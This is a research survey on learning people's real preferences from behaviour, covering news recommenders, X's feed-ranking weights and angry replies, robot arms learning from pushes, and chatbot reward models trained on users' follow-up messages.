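In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) had 898 people rate how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They trained one recommender on the actual preferences and another on the ideal ones. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to 42 of the articles, then were recommended one of the remaining ten, chosen by one of the models or at random.

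The table compares the two models' recommendations among the 2,504 people for whom they differed. Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it. All figures except those in the first row are average ratings out of 7.

| Response | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
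| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received the ideal recommendation would also pay about 19% more per month for the service. A system trained on clicks or on ratings of enjoyment would have selected the other model. People therefore evaluate an experience differently depending on whether they are asked about pleasure or benefit.

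The higher ratings for using the service again fit the idea that worthwhile content brings people back, but the difference was small and nobody had to actually use the service again. Each participant also read only one article, and readers who were glad to have read one article of personal finance tips might leave after a month of them. The feeling of being better off may also partly repeat the original ratings, since people may think they ought to feel improved by the sort of article they think they ought to read.

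### Asking before the session

If people say what they want to do before temptation appears, a system can compare their later behaviour with that intention. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer assistant that works this way. The user types an intention, such as "study", and a language model asks up to two questions to make it more specific. The model then checks the screen every two seconds and sends a gentle notification if the activity no longer seems to fit. The user can tell the assistant when it is wrong. The assistant can treat a lecture on YouTube differently from a music video, which a time limit for the whole site cannot do.

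In a three-week trial, 22 people used the assistant, a simpler program that reminded them of their intention, and a program that only recorded their activity. They were off task 10.4% of the time with the assistant and 16.6% with the simple reminders. Their own ratings of how well they had kept to their intentions also rose, from 4.23 to 4.44. A language model judged what counted as off task, so the difference in off-task time may partly reflect people learning what the assistant would accept. The improvement in self-ratings is smaller but does not depend on the model's judgement.

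The trial covered work on a computer, where people usually have a task in mind. Many people open a feed without one, and those who have one often drift. *Before You Scroll Again* cites an analysis of more than 34,000 smartphone screenshots in which about 60% of sessions drifted from their original purpose. Regret was highest when people departed from their purpose or had not meant to use the phone at all. But someone who opens an app to answer a message and finds photographs of a friend's wedding may be glad to have drifted. A stated intention is good evidence of what the person wanted at the start, but the system still needs a way to notice when they change their mind.

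### Which preference should count

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the slow system's preferences as the user's actual ones. Agan and colleagues do the same for convenience, while granting that nobody can know a person's true preferences for certain. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) compares recommenders with software that learns from a radiologist's on-the-spot diagnoses when the aim is to capture their considered judgement. But a biopsy can show that the considered diagnosis was right, whereas no similar test can show that a viewer is right to regret this morning that they kept watching last night.

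The best evidence for siding with the slow system is that people will pay to restrain themselves. Participants in the screen-time experiment would give up $4.20 on average for three weeks' access to the limits. They also reported losing less sleep and procrastinating less when they had access. It is hard to imagine anyone paying to be more impulsive tomorrow. However, part of this asymmetry comes from the order of events. In the morning a person can lock the apps they will want in the evening, but in the evening they can't stop their morning self from setting the lock.

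Reflection has its own biases. People may report the tastes they think they should have, and someone with strict ideals may feel guilty about a harmless evening of gossip. Khambatta's participants enjoyed articles more when the articles matched their actual preferences, and it is not obvious that enjoyment should count for less than a sense of improvement.

A company that shows a finance article to someone who would rather click on a scandal is open to the charge of paternalism, because it overrules that person's choice for their own good. Khambatta and colleagues reply that their method learns each person's own ideals, whereas most nudges need a designer to decide what is best for everyone. That answers part of the objection, but the designer still decides that ideals should outweigh wants. Letting users make that decision would be less paternalistic, and Khambatta and colleagues also suggest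 letting people set how often they see each kind of content.

Some economists have tried to avoid choosing between the two selves. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose ranking one option above another only if people never choose the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. If someone picks the same article in a hurry and on reflection, the ranking is clear. If the two choices conflict, the method leaves the options unranked unless there is independent evidence that one choice was a mistake, such as a misunderstanding of the options.

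This would settle a fair number of cases. If Khambatta's three groups were about the same size, the actual and ideal models agreed on the best article for roughly two in five people. But it gives no answer for someone who plans in the morning to stop at ten, then at ten chooses to continue. Calling the later choice a mistake because it was impulsive would assume the point in dispute.

Robert Sugden objects to the wider project of recovering people's true preferences. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), he, Infante and Lecouteux argue that the project assumes a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology, and that psychology gives no reason to think such an agent exists. If so, the slow system in the model may have no settled wishes to discover. Sugden would instead judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they turn out to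 want. An easy way to switch off autoplay clearly passes that test. A time limit that locks until the next day is harder to judge, because it gives people the option to commit in the morning by removing their option to keep watching in the evening.

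## Angry replies read as interest on X

Someone who writes a furious reply to a political post usually means it, and may well still agree with it the next morning. The feed misreads the reply if it counts it as evidence that they want more posts like the one they objected to.

### How X scores a post

X, known as Twitter until July 2023, fills its default "For You" feed with posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers. For each candidate post, a model predicts how likely this user is to take each of many actions, such as liking it or replying. The feed multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

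$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k P_k$$

$P_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$, and $w_k$ is its weight, which is negative for actions such as reporting a post. Some adjustments follow, including a 25% reduction for posts by strangers.

The company first published code for the feed in March 2023. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), the weights in that older repository all default to zero, so outsiders relied on figures in an accompanying document. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives those as 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In August 2026, X published a new set, which cut the reply weight to 5. Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists them, including these:

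| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights apply to predictions about one viewer, so a single report does not cancel 468 likes. Rare actions get large weights partly because their probabilities are small.

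The formula has one term for replies, whether they are thanks, jokes or insults. In an invented example, a user follows both a friend and a political commentator they often argue with:

| | Friend's holiday photo | Commentator's insult |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 4% |
| Score with a reply weight of 13.5 | 0.235 | 0.545 |
| Score with a reply weight of 5 | 0.150 | 0.205 |

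The insult ranks first under both sets of weights. The user could prevent this by pressing "Not interested" on such posts. With the August weights, a predicted chance of about one in 210 that the user will press it would cancel the insult's score. But the Kuaishou records showed that people seldom use such buttons, and a predicted chance of one in 1,000 would take only about 0.04 off the score.

### An audit of what the algorithm chose

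In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's algorithm picked posts that users wanted. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, then recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts the algorithm had chosen for each user, keeping them hidden while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed.

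Users then answered questions about both sets of posts, mixed together in random order. For each post, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see similar posts. For political posts, they also judged whether the author was hostile to political opponents. The table shows how the algorithm's posts differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations. A difference of 0.47 means the averages differed by nearly half the typical spread among chronological posts.

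| | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to political opponents | not asked | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see posts like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Of the political posts that the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to opponents, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but they said they wanted its political posts less than the chronological ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so it was a success by that measure even though it chose political posts that users wanted less.

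This is good evidence that engagement and stated preferences diverge on politics. It is weaker evidence about replies, because the algorithm combined ten kinds of engagement and the audit did not separate them. The chronological feed also contained only posts from accounts that users had chosen to follow, so part of the difference may come from adding strangers' posts. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. They also rated every post in turn, whereas in normal use they would have scrolled past many.

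### Ranking posts by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same posts. Each user had rated about 20, and the researchers scored each post 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more. The ten highest-scoring posts, with ties broken at random, made up the new feed. These posts were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's choices, and they left readers happier.

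However, the new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the other side. It was less hostile mainly because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Twitter's algorithm had increased the share of political posts from the other side, from 11% in the chronological feed to 16%. Ranking by stated preference could therefore produce a feed that is calmer but also more of an echo chamber.

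Agan and colleagues found the opposite for race and religion on Facebook, where users' stated wishes favoured their own group less than the feed did. People may endorse political favouritism on reflection, in which case asking them to think again would not remove it.

The echo-chamber result comes from a small pool of posts, about half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm. Users might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if there had been more of them. Milli and colleagues also tried a version that broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, which greatly reduced hostility without showing people more posts from their own side. At least within this pool, users were indifferent between enough posts that the way ties were broken made a difference.

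### Replies that conflict with people's values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, examined replies more directly. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a questionnaire on the 19 basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism. A browser extension collected their For You feeds and posts from accounts they followed, and the researchers scored the values expressed in those posts.

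The accounts users followed mostly reflected the users' own values. But across users, the values people stated correlated negatively with the values in the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify.

The researchers' explanation is that people like posts they agree with and reply to posts they object to. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but the feed appeared to learn more from them than from the far more common likes. This could happen under the 2023 weights, which were 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like. If all the other interactions were likes and the model's predictions were accurate on average, replies would supply about two thirds of the average score (0.068 × 13.5 = 0.92, against 0.932 × 0.5 = 0.47). With a reply weight of 5, they would supply about two fifths.

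The researchers write in an article republished by Stuff that the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. They attribute the gap to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to, which would strengthen the feedback loop. Epstein more cautiously told 404 Media that X might simply have more right-wing content.

An observational study like this can show that the mismatch exists and that the accounts people follow don't explain it, but it can't establish that replies cause it. The feed may show people objectionable posts for some other reason, and people may reply because they see them. The algorithm could also create the partisan gap by favouring certain values overall. Epstein and colleagues found that it was most likely to amplify posts about tradition, rules and safety, and most likely to demote posts about caring for others and protecting nature.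 If it did this to everyone, people who cared most about the demoted values would get a mismatched feed even if they never replied to anything.

The best test would be to change the reply weight for randomly chosen users and see whether their feeds moved closer to their values. Only X can do this, but outside researchers can randomise which feed people use. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction. The experiment tested the whole algorithm, so it does not isolate the effect of the reply weight.

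### X's change to the reply predictor

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to 404 Media's article in August 2026 by saying that the algorithm no longer favoured replies as the study described. Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts designed to make people angry), and that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. According to Bier, X had given the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post" the month before, and this had reduced ragebait to roughly a tenth of its previous level.

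The admission supports Epstein and colleagues' explanation, since Bier had access to X's internal data and little reason to concede the point. The claimed reduction is harder to assess because the statement left out how X measured ragebait, over what period, and whether other changes contributed.

The boost in the published code is also smaller. By JOPR's reading, X adds 15 to the normal reply weight of 5 when the author and the viewer follow each other, which multiplies the weight by four rather than 15. The bonus applies only to original posts. Bier may have been describing the added 15 points loosely, or X may have changed the setting before it published the code.

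In the earlier example, a reply weight of 20 raises the friend's photo from 0.150 to 0.300, above the commentator's insult at 0.205. The insult keeps the same score and ranks lower only because the friend has posted something, so the change should help less for people with few friends on X. The boost in effect treats friendship as a clue to what a reply means. This is sensible, since people probably reply more warmly to friends than to strangers, but a friend who posts provocations gets the same boost.

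X has also begun to label posts that push people to reply. According to a description in the code from December 2026, quoted by Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, predicted replies to a labelled post do not count towards its ranking. One of the switches controlling this is not public, so outsiders cannot confirm that the rule is in force. By then X had also raised the penalty for a predicted "Not interested" from 43.2 to 55.72. But the weight of a like had risen proportionally more, to 0.708, so relative to a like the penalty fell from about 86 times the weight to about 79.

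### Setting values or asking in words

Reweighting replies helps everyone at once and requires no effort from users, but the platform still has to guess why people act. If it reduces the weight of all replies, it also discounts the evidence in friendly ones. Other signals can be ambiguous too. Copying a link has the largest positive weight on X's list, but people also send friends posts that appal them. A platform could check the text of each reply for signs of objection, which it can't do with a click. Even then, some people enjoy arguing and would want more posts to argue with.

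Another option is to let users say which values their feed should favour. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with the same 19 values. A language model labels the values each post expresses, users set how much to amplify or dampen each value, and the system ranks posts by the combined score. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people compared a value-ranked version of their own X feed with the engagement-ranked one, without being told which was which. Participants could tell the two feeds apart, although this became harder when they had adjusted several values at once.

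The new order had little in common with X's. Across 188 feeds, the average Kendall's tau was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The two rankings put a pair of posts in the same order only about 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

These experiments show that users can recognise the feed they asked for, but not that they are better off with it. A feed that matches someone's values also may not be less hostile. An insulting post about people who pollute rivers may express a strong concern for nature, so a user who values nature would see more posts like it. Epstein also warned that such feeds could become "value echo chambers", though people who value hearing other views might choose a more varied feed.

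Meta lets users of its social network Threads make requests in their own words, such as "more NBA news" or "less politics". *Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model turns each request into a search plan with topics to include and exclude. The system can save the plan and apply it to new posts, so a single request can affect the feed for days.

In a blind check of 296 pairs of requests and posts, human raters agreed with 94.4% of the automated judge's verdicts that a post was fully relevant. In a comparison of ways to find posts, the full system filled 7.73 of 20 places with posts the judge rated highly, compared with 6.61 for a simpler version. In a randomised test on live traffic, having a language model rerank the posts cut the share judged irrelevant from 4.78% to 2.80%. These figures measure whether posts fit the request, not whether people were happier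 with their feeds.

A request in words can make clear what a reply leaves ambiguous. Someone who argues with political posts may want no politics at all, or may want political news without the insults. However, the system has to match each request to a fixed set of labels, so it could act on the second request only if it had a label for insulting posts.

Both approaches depend on users knowing that the controls exist and bothering to use them. Showing people how their feed works could help. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets users see and change how it ranks posts. For people who never use such controls, the result still depends on how the platform interprets their replies. The platform could also set the reply weight using the small survey that Agan and colleagues proposed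 for correcting clicks.

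## Pushing a robot arm: corrections with unintended parts

People usually push a robot's arm on purpose, but they may not intend everything the push does. Suppose a robot is carrying someone's coffee to a table and holds the cup too high. The person sitting next to it pushes the arm down and, because of the angle, also pulls the cup towards themselves. They meant only to lower the cup, but the arm's sensors register a single force.

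Robots that work near people have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing until the task is over. In the noisy-rational model, this amounts to setting $\beta$ to zero, as if pushes carried no information about what people want. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues instead assumed that people push because the robot is doing something wrong, and used each push to change the robot's objective.

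### From a push to a new objective

The robot scores each possible path by its features, such as how close the cup stays to the table. The score is $\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ lists the feature totals along a path $\xi$ and $\theta$ lists the weight on each feature. The designers choose the features, and the robot learns the weights.

A push acts at one moment, so the robot first estimates the whole path that the person had in mind. It does this by bending its planned path in the direction of the push:

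$$\xi_{\text{new}} = \xi_{\text{old}} + \mu A^{-1} U$$

Here $U$ is the push and $\mu$ sets how far the path bends. The matrix $A$ links each point to its neighbours, so that the path curves smoothly instead of jumping at one point. The weights then move by the difference in features between the two paths:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\bigl(\Phi(\xi_{\text{new}}) - \Phi(\xi_{\text{old}})\bigr)$$

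The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Bajcsy and colleagues derive this rule from the noisy-rational model. After some approximations, the best weights are those that maximise

$$\theta \cdot \bigl(\Phi(\xi_{\text{new}}) - \Phi(\xi_{\text{old}})\bigr) - \frac{\lVert\theta - \theta_{\text{old}}\rVert^2}{2\alpha}$$

The first term favours weights that score the bent path above the old one, and the second penalises large changes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule.

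In an invented version of the coffee example, the robot has features for closeness to the table, closeness to the person, and path length. The weights on the first two start at zero, and the weight on path length stays fixed. The learning rate is 0.1.

| | Closeness to the table | Closeness to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Change caused by the push | +3 | +2 |
| Weight after the push | 0.3 | 0.2 |
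| Weight the person wanted | 0.3 | 0 |

The robot now plans to carry the cup lower for the rest of the trip, as the person wanted, but also nearer to them. They then have to push the arm away to undo the second change. If they pull the arm towards their body every time they correct it, the error is systematic and the unwanted weight keeps growing.

Learning weights has an advantage over following the bent path, because a robot that learns to avoid one obstacle will also avoid the next without further pushes. But a mistaken weight will also affect the rest of the task.

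Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule with ten people, who each corrected both a learning robot and a spring-like one. The three tasks were to keep a cup upright, carry it lower, and keep it away from a laptop. People used significantly less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned. On average, they rated how well it understood them at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the spring-like robot. However, each task had only one weight to learn, so a push could not change the wrong one. The researchers also told participants to correct the robot, so the study did not test accidental bumps.

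### Updating one feature at a time

In 2018 the group proposed a fix, described in full in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021). It assumes that at any moment the person means to change only one feature. Ideally, the robot would work out how changing each weight would alter its best path, and pick the feature whose effect best matches the push. That takes too long to compute during a push, so the robot instead picks the feature that changed most and updates only that weight. In the coffee example, closeness to the table changed by 3 and closeness to the person by 2, so the weights become 0.3 and 0, as the person wanted.

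Losey and colleagues first tried this on a simulated person who tends to pull the cup towards their body. This person had to correct the robot at 5.24 time steps on average when it updated every weight, but at only 3.56 when it updated one at a time. With a simulated person who pushed perfectly, the two rules gave the same result.

They then asked 12 people to teach a real arm with both rules. The arm carried the cup too high in one task, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers showed participants the path to aim for and told them which rule the robot was using. The table shows how updating one weight at a time compared with updating all of them.

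| | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights overall | No clear difference | Better |
| Learned cup angle | Better | Better |
| Learned height | Worse | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |

On the harder task, the rule significantly improved the overall weights (p < 0.0001), but on the easier task, where people were trying to teach only height, it gave a significantly worse result for height (p < 0.001). One possible reason is that whenever a push tilted the cup more than it lowered it, the rule attributed the whole push to the angle and learned nothing about height.

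Participants felt they had to undo fewer mistakes with the one-at-a-time rule. But the researchers found no significant difference in how hard or how long people pushed, or in how good the arm's actual path was overall. The rule mainly improved what the robot had learned by the end.

The rule also works only if the intended change is the largest. If the push had lowered the cup by 2 and accidentally pulled it closer by 3, the robot would have learned only the mistake. Which change counts as largest depends on how the designers scale the features, and Losey and colleagues scaled theirs to be equally sensitive.

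The rule also fails when someone means to correct two things at once. Suppose the person in the coffee example wanted the cup both lower and closer. The push would be the same, but the robot should now update both weights, because updating only one would miss part of the request. The robot can't tell from the push's sensor data whether the person meant one change or both.

People in the harder task also wanted two changes, but the rule still worked well there. It selects a feature again at each moment, so people could correct the height first and then the angle. Knowing which rule the robot was using may have encouraged them to push for one change at a time.

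### When no known objective explains the push

Both rules assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the person cares about. Suppose it has one for height but none for distance from the person. Someone who pushes the arm away from their body will probably also move it down a little, and the robot will infer that they want the cup lower. Updating one feature at a time does not help, because height is the only feature available.

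*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposed checking how well the robot's features explain a push before learning from it. The method assumes people do not push harder than they need to. Someone who wants the cup lower will push it roughly straight down, so a mostly sideways push was probably meant to change something else.

The robot calculates the weakest push, $u^*$, that would have produced the same change in its features, and compares it with the actual push, $u$. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the resulting estimate of $\beta$ as

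$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,\bigl(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\bigr)}$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can apply force and $\lambda$ sets the cost of effort. Instead of fixing $\beta$ in advance, the robot estimates it from each push, as a measure of how well its own features explain what the person did.

For an invented robot whose only feature is height, with $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, three pushes give these results:

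| Push | Force down | Force sideways | Wasted effort, $\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2$ | $\hat\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly straight down | 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Down, but clumsy | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Away from the person's body | 1 | 3 | 9 | 0.11 |

The robot then scales its update by $w$, the estimated probability that the push concerned a feature it has:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\, w\,\bigl(\Phi(\xi_{\text{new}}) - \Phi(\xi_{\text{old}})\bigr)$$

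When $w$ is 1, this is the original rule, and when $w$ is 0, the robot learns nothing. If the push away from the body changes the height feature by 1 and $w$ is 0.1, the weight on height moves by 0.01 instead of 0.1.

This check works because the effort of a push depends on its direction. A click takes about the same effort whatever the reason for it, so estimating $\beta$ from clicks requires outside information, such as the language model's judgements that Horter and colleagues used.

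### Testing the confidence estimate

To work out which values of $\hat\beta$ to trust, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a particular feature of a robot arm's motion with a single push. They calculated $\hat\beta$ using different sets of features for the robot. It was significantly higher when the set included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still changed the other features noticeably, so a robot using the original rule would have learned from them.

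Another 12 people corrected the cup's height or angle, both with a robot that had the relevant feature and with one that did not. When the feature was missing, estimating $\beta$ brought the arm's path significantly closer to the target than keeping $\beta$ fixed did (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not detectably differ (p = 0.9991). This is good evidence that estimating $\beta$ reduces unintended learning without doing much harm to ordinary learning, at least with this arm and these few features.

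Participants also noticed less unintended learning, but they did not rate the robot better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, because a robot with no feature for the cup's angle cannot learn to hold it upright.

The method needs examples of pushes whose purpose the researchers already know, much as Ghosal and colleagues needed a known goal to fit $\beta$ to each person. Bobu and colleagues could not automate this calibration. A robot in someone's home would need a source of such examples, and people there may push differently from volunteers following instructions.

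### A slip or a missing concept

A low $\hat\beta$ means that the robot's features explain a push poorly, but it does not show why. The person may want something the robot has no feature for, may have bumped the arm by accident, or may have meant to lower the cup but done it clumsily, as in the second row of the table. Bobu and colleagues add that the method cannot distinguish incomplete features from a wrong model of how people push.

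Learning less is cautious in all these cases, but not always enough. A robot can safely learn nothing from an accidental bump, but if it misses a real wish, the person has to keep pushing. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with someone could stop and ask what they meant. Repeated pushes are some evidence of a real wish, since people rarely bump an arm in the same way several times. But an awkward seat could make someone pull the arm sideways every time without meaning to.

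A high $\hat\beta$ can also be misleading. In the 2020 work, 12 people guided the arm through whole movements while keeping the cup away from their bodies, a goal for which the robot had no feature. From one starting position, some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot did have a feature for that. From such a path, it inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Paths that passed near the laptop gave low confidence, so more varied examples can help expose such errors.

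The opposite problem arose when people had to keep the cup close to the table. They lowered it gradually, but the robot's feature gave the best score to lowering it to table height immediately and keeping it there. A single sensible demonstration therefore looked noisy, although all 12 together indicated the right objective. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023) describes another possibility, that the robot has the right feature but did not learn it well enough for the current arrangement of objects. In that case, asking the person to teach a new feature would be the wrong remedy.

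### Evidence beyond a single push

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) considers several pushes together instead of comparing each one separately with the robot's previous behaviour. This could help when the second push is only meant to undo a side effect of the first. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) addresses the related problem that noisy corrections can make fast learning rules unstable.

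*TATIC* (2026) describes a system that infers from brief pushes both how the arm should move and which of several task-level intentions the person has. The system scored 0.904 out of 1 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights each intention equally. A classifier like this can choose only from its list of intentions, so it would misread an accidental bump unless the list included "no intention".

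The timing of a push may also help show what the person meant. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) argues that timing can reflect the person's judgement of the robot's performance. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested this idea on 876 corrections by 120 people. Their method treats the corrected path as better than what the robot was about to do, but not necessarily as ideal. It also compares moments before the push, assuming that the robot's behaviour seemed worse and worse until the person stepped in. Another version assumes that the behaviour first seemed to improve.

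Comparisons with the corrected path were particularly useful for inferring the person's goal, while those from before the push were better for predicting when people would step in. Using both kinds of comparison worked well on both tests, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data. In the coffee example, if the cup had been rising while its distance from the person stayed the same, the timing would suggest that height was the problem. But the method assumes that people step in when the robot's behaviour gets worse, so it would treat an accidental bump as a complaint about whatever the arm had just been doing.

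## Thanks, copying and silence in chatbot conversations

Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can explain what is wrong with it, which should be easier to interpret than a push on a robot's arm. But many people ask for the next thing they need, copy the answer without comment, or leave. Those who comment may thank the chatbot for trying when it has failed, or complain about an answer that was right. These reactions are implicit feedback, unlike the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI has used in training.

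### Sorting follow-up messages

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained a reward model on what users wrote after each answer. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. A language model classified about 82% of 10,000 follow-up messages as expressing no judgement of the previous answer, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. In a sample the researchers read, about 86% of the neutral messages were unrelated new requests, which could come from a satisfied user or from one who had given up.

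Feedback looks more common under a broader definition. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, counted a reworded request or a request for missing details as negative feedback. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback by this standard. But a user who asks for labels on a chart's axes may be pointing out a fault or just thinking of the next step. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort the same messages into positive, negative and neither, it matched the hand labels only 55% of the time.

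Peng and colleagues told their classifier to choose "neutral" unless it had strong evidence of something else. It used five levels:

| Level | Typical message | Training score |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | The answer is wrong or off the point | 1 |
| Error correction | The user wanted Python, not C++ | 2 |
| Neutral | The next question, without comment | Left out |
| Positive engagement | Interest in taking the idea further | 3 |
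| Explicit satisfaction | The problem is solved | 4 |

To get more positive examples, they relabelled about 12,000 neutral messages that closely resembled a positive message no more than two turns away. The instructions also let the classifier judge the answer directly when the user's message was unclear. Some of the 186,000 final labels may therefore reflect a language model's opinion of the answer instead of the user's.

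The four scores have an order, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. The reward model therefore learns three yes-or-no predictions: whether the score is above 1, above 2 and above 3. If $p_k$ is the predicted probability that the score is above $k$, and $z_k$ is 1 if it really is and 0 if not, the loss and the final reward are

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\bigl[z_k\ln p_k + (1-z_k)\ln(1-p_k)\bigr], \qquad R = 1 + p_1 + p_2 + p_3$$

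For an answer with a score of 3, the three targets are 1, 1 and 0. If the model predicts 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the reward is 2.8. The training requires no assumption about the size of the steps, but the final sum weights them equally.

Peng and colleagues compared their reward model with eight existing ones, most of which had learned from large sets of paired answers. Theirs scored 69.7% on a test of whether a reward model can ignore superficial style, while the best of the other eight scored 62.8%. Seven of the eight did better than theirs on RewardBench, a more general test. Ordinary follow-up messages evidently contain a good deal of usable information, even though most of them express no judgement.

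### Complaints about correct refusals

Users often complain when a chatbot refuses a harmful request, even when the refusal was right. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for such complaints, and corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset. They trained a smaller version of the reward model with and without this correction, and tested which of two responses each one preferred.

| Test | With the correction | Without it |
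|---|---|---|
| Prefers a refusal when the request is harmful | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Prefers a helpful answer when the request is harmless | 72.0% | 97.0% |

Without the correction, the reward model favoured answering almost everything. The correction made it too cautious with some harmless requests, but the average of the two scores rose from 63% to 81%.

The 572 wrong labels, though few, could matter this much because refusals are rare. Liu and colleagues found refusals in fewer than 1% of the WildChat answers they sampled, so the wrong labels may account for a large part of what the reward model learned about refusing. The errors were also all in the same direction, as with the stray taps beside the close button.

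These complaints are genuine. The users wanted an answer and were annoyed not to get one, so better detection of intent would not remove the complaints. The label records the user's preference correctly, but the developer has other reasons to override it, such as harm to other people. Praise can cause the same problem. Liu and colleagues noticed that users tended to praise a chatbot for answering improper requests. In one of their two datasets, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get round the model's safety rules, and the users were encouraging it to continue.

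### Answers that nobody copies

Copying an answer, like keeping suggested code, seems to show that the user found it useful. Not copying it is harder to interpret, because people often copy a factual answer into a document but rarely copy a reply from a casual chat, even when they enjoyed it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a method called ImplicitRM that allows for this. It treats a copy as the product of two hidden facts:

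$$C = L \times T$$

$L$ is 1 if the user likes the answer, $T$ is 1 if the user is inclined to act on such a liking, and $C$ is 1 if the user copies the answer. Otherwise each is 0. A copy therefore needs both. If $r$ is the probability that the user likes the answer and $t$ is the propensity to act, the model treats the two as independent for a given question and answer. This gives four groups, shown here for an answer with $r = 0.6$ and $t = 0.3$:

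| Liked? | Inclined to act? | Copied? | Share of all cases | Share of uncopied cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% | – |
| Yes | No | No | 42% | 51% |
| No | Yes | No | 12% | 15% |
| No | No | No | 28% | 34% |

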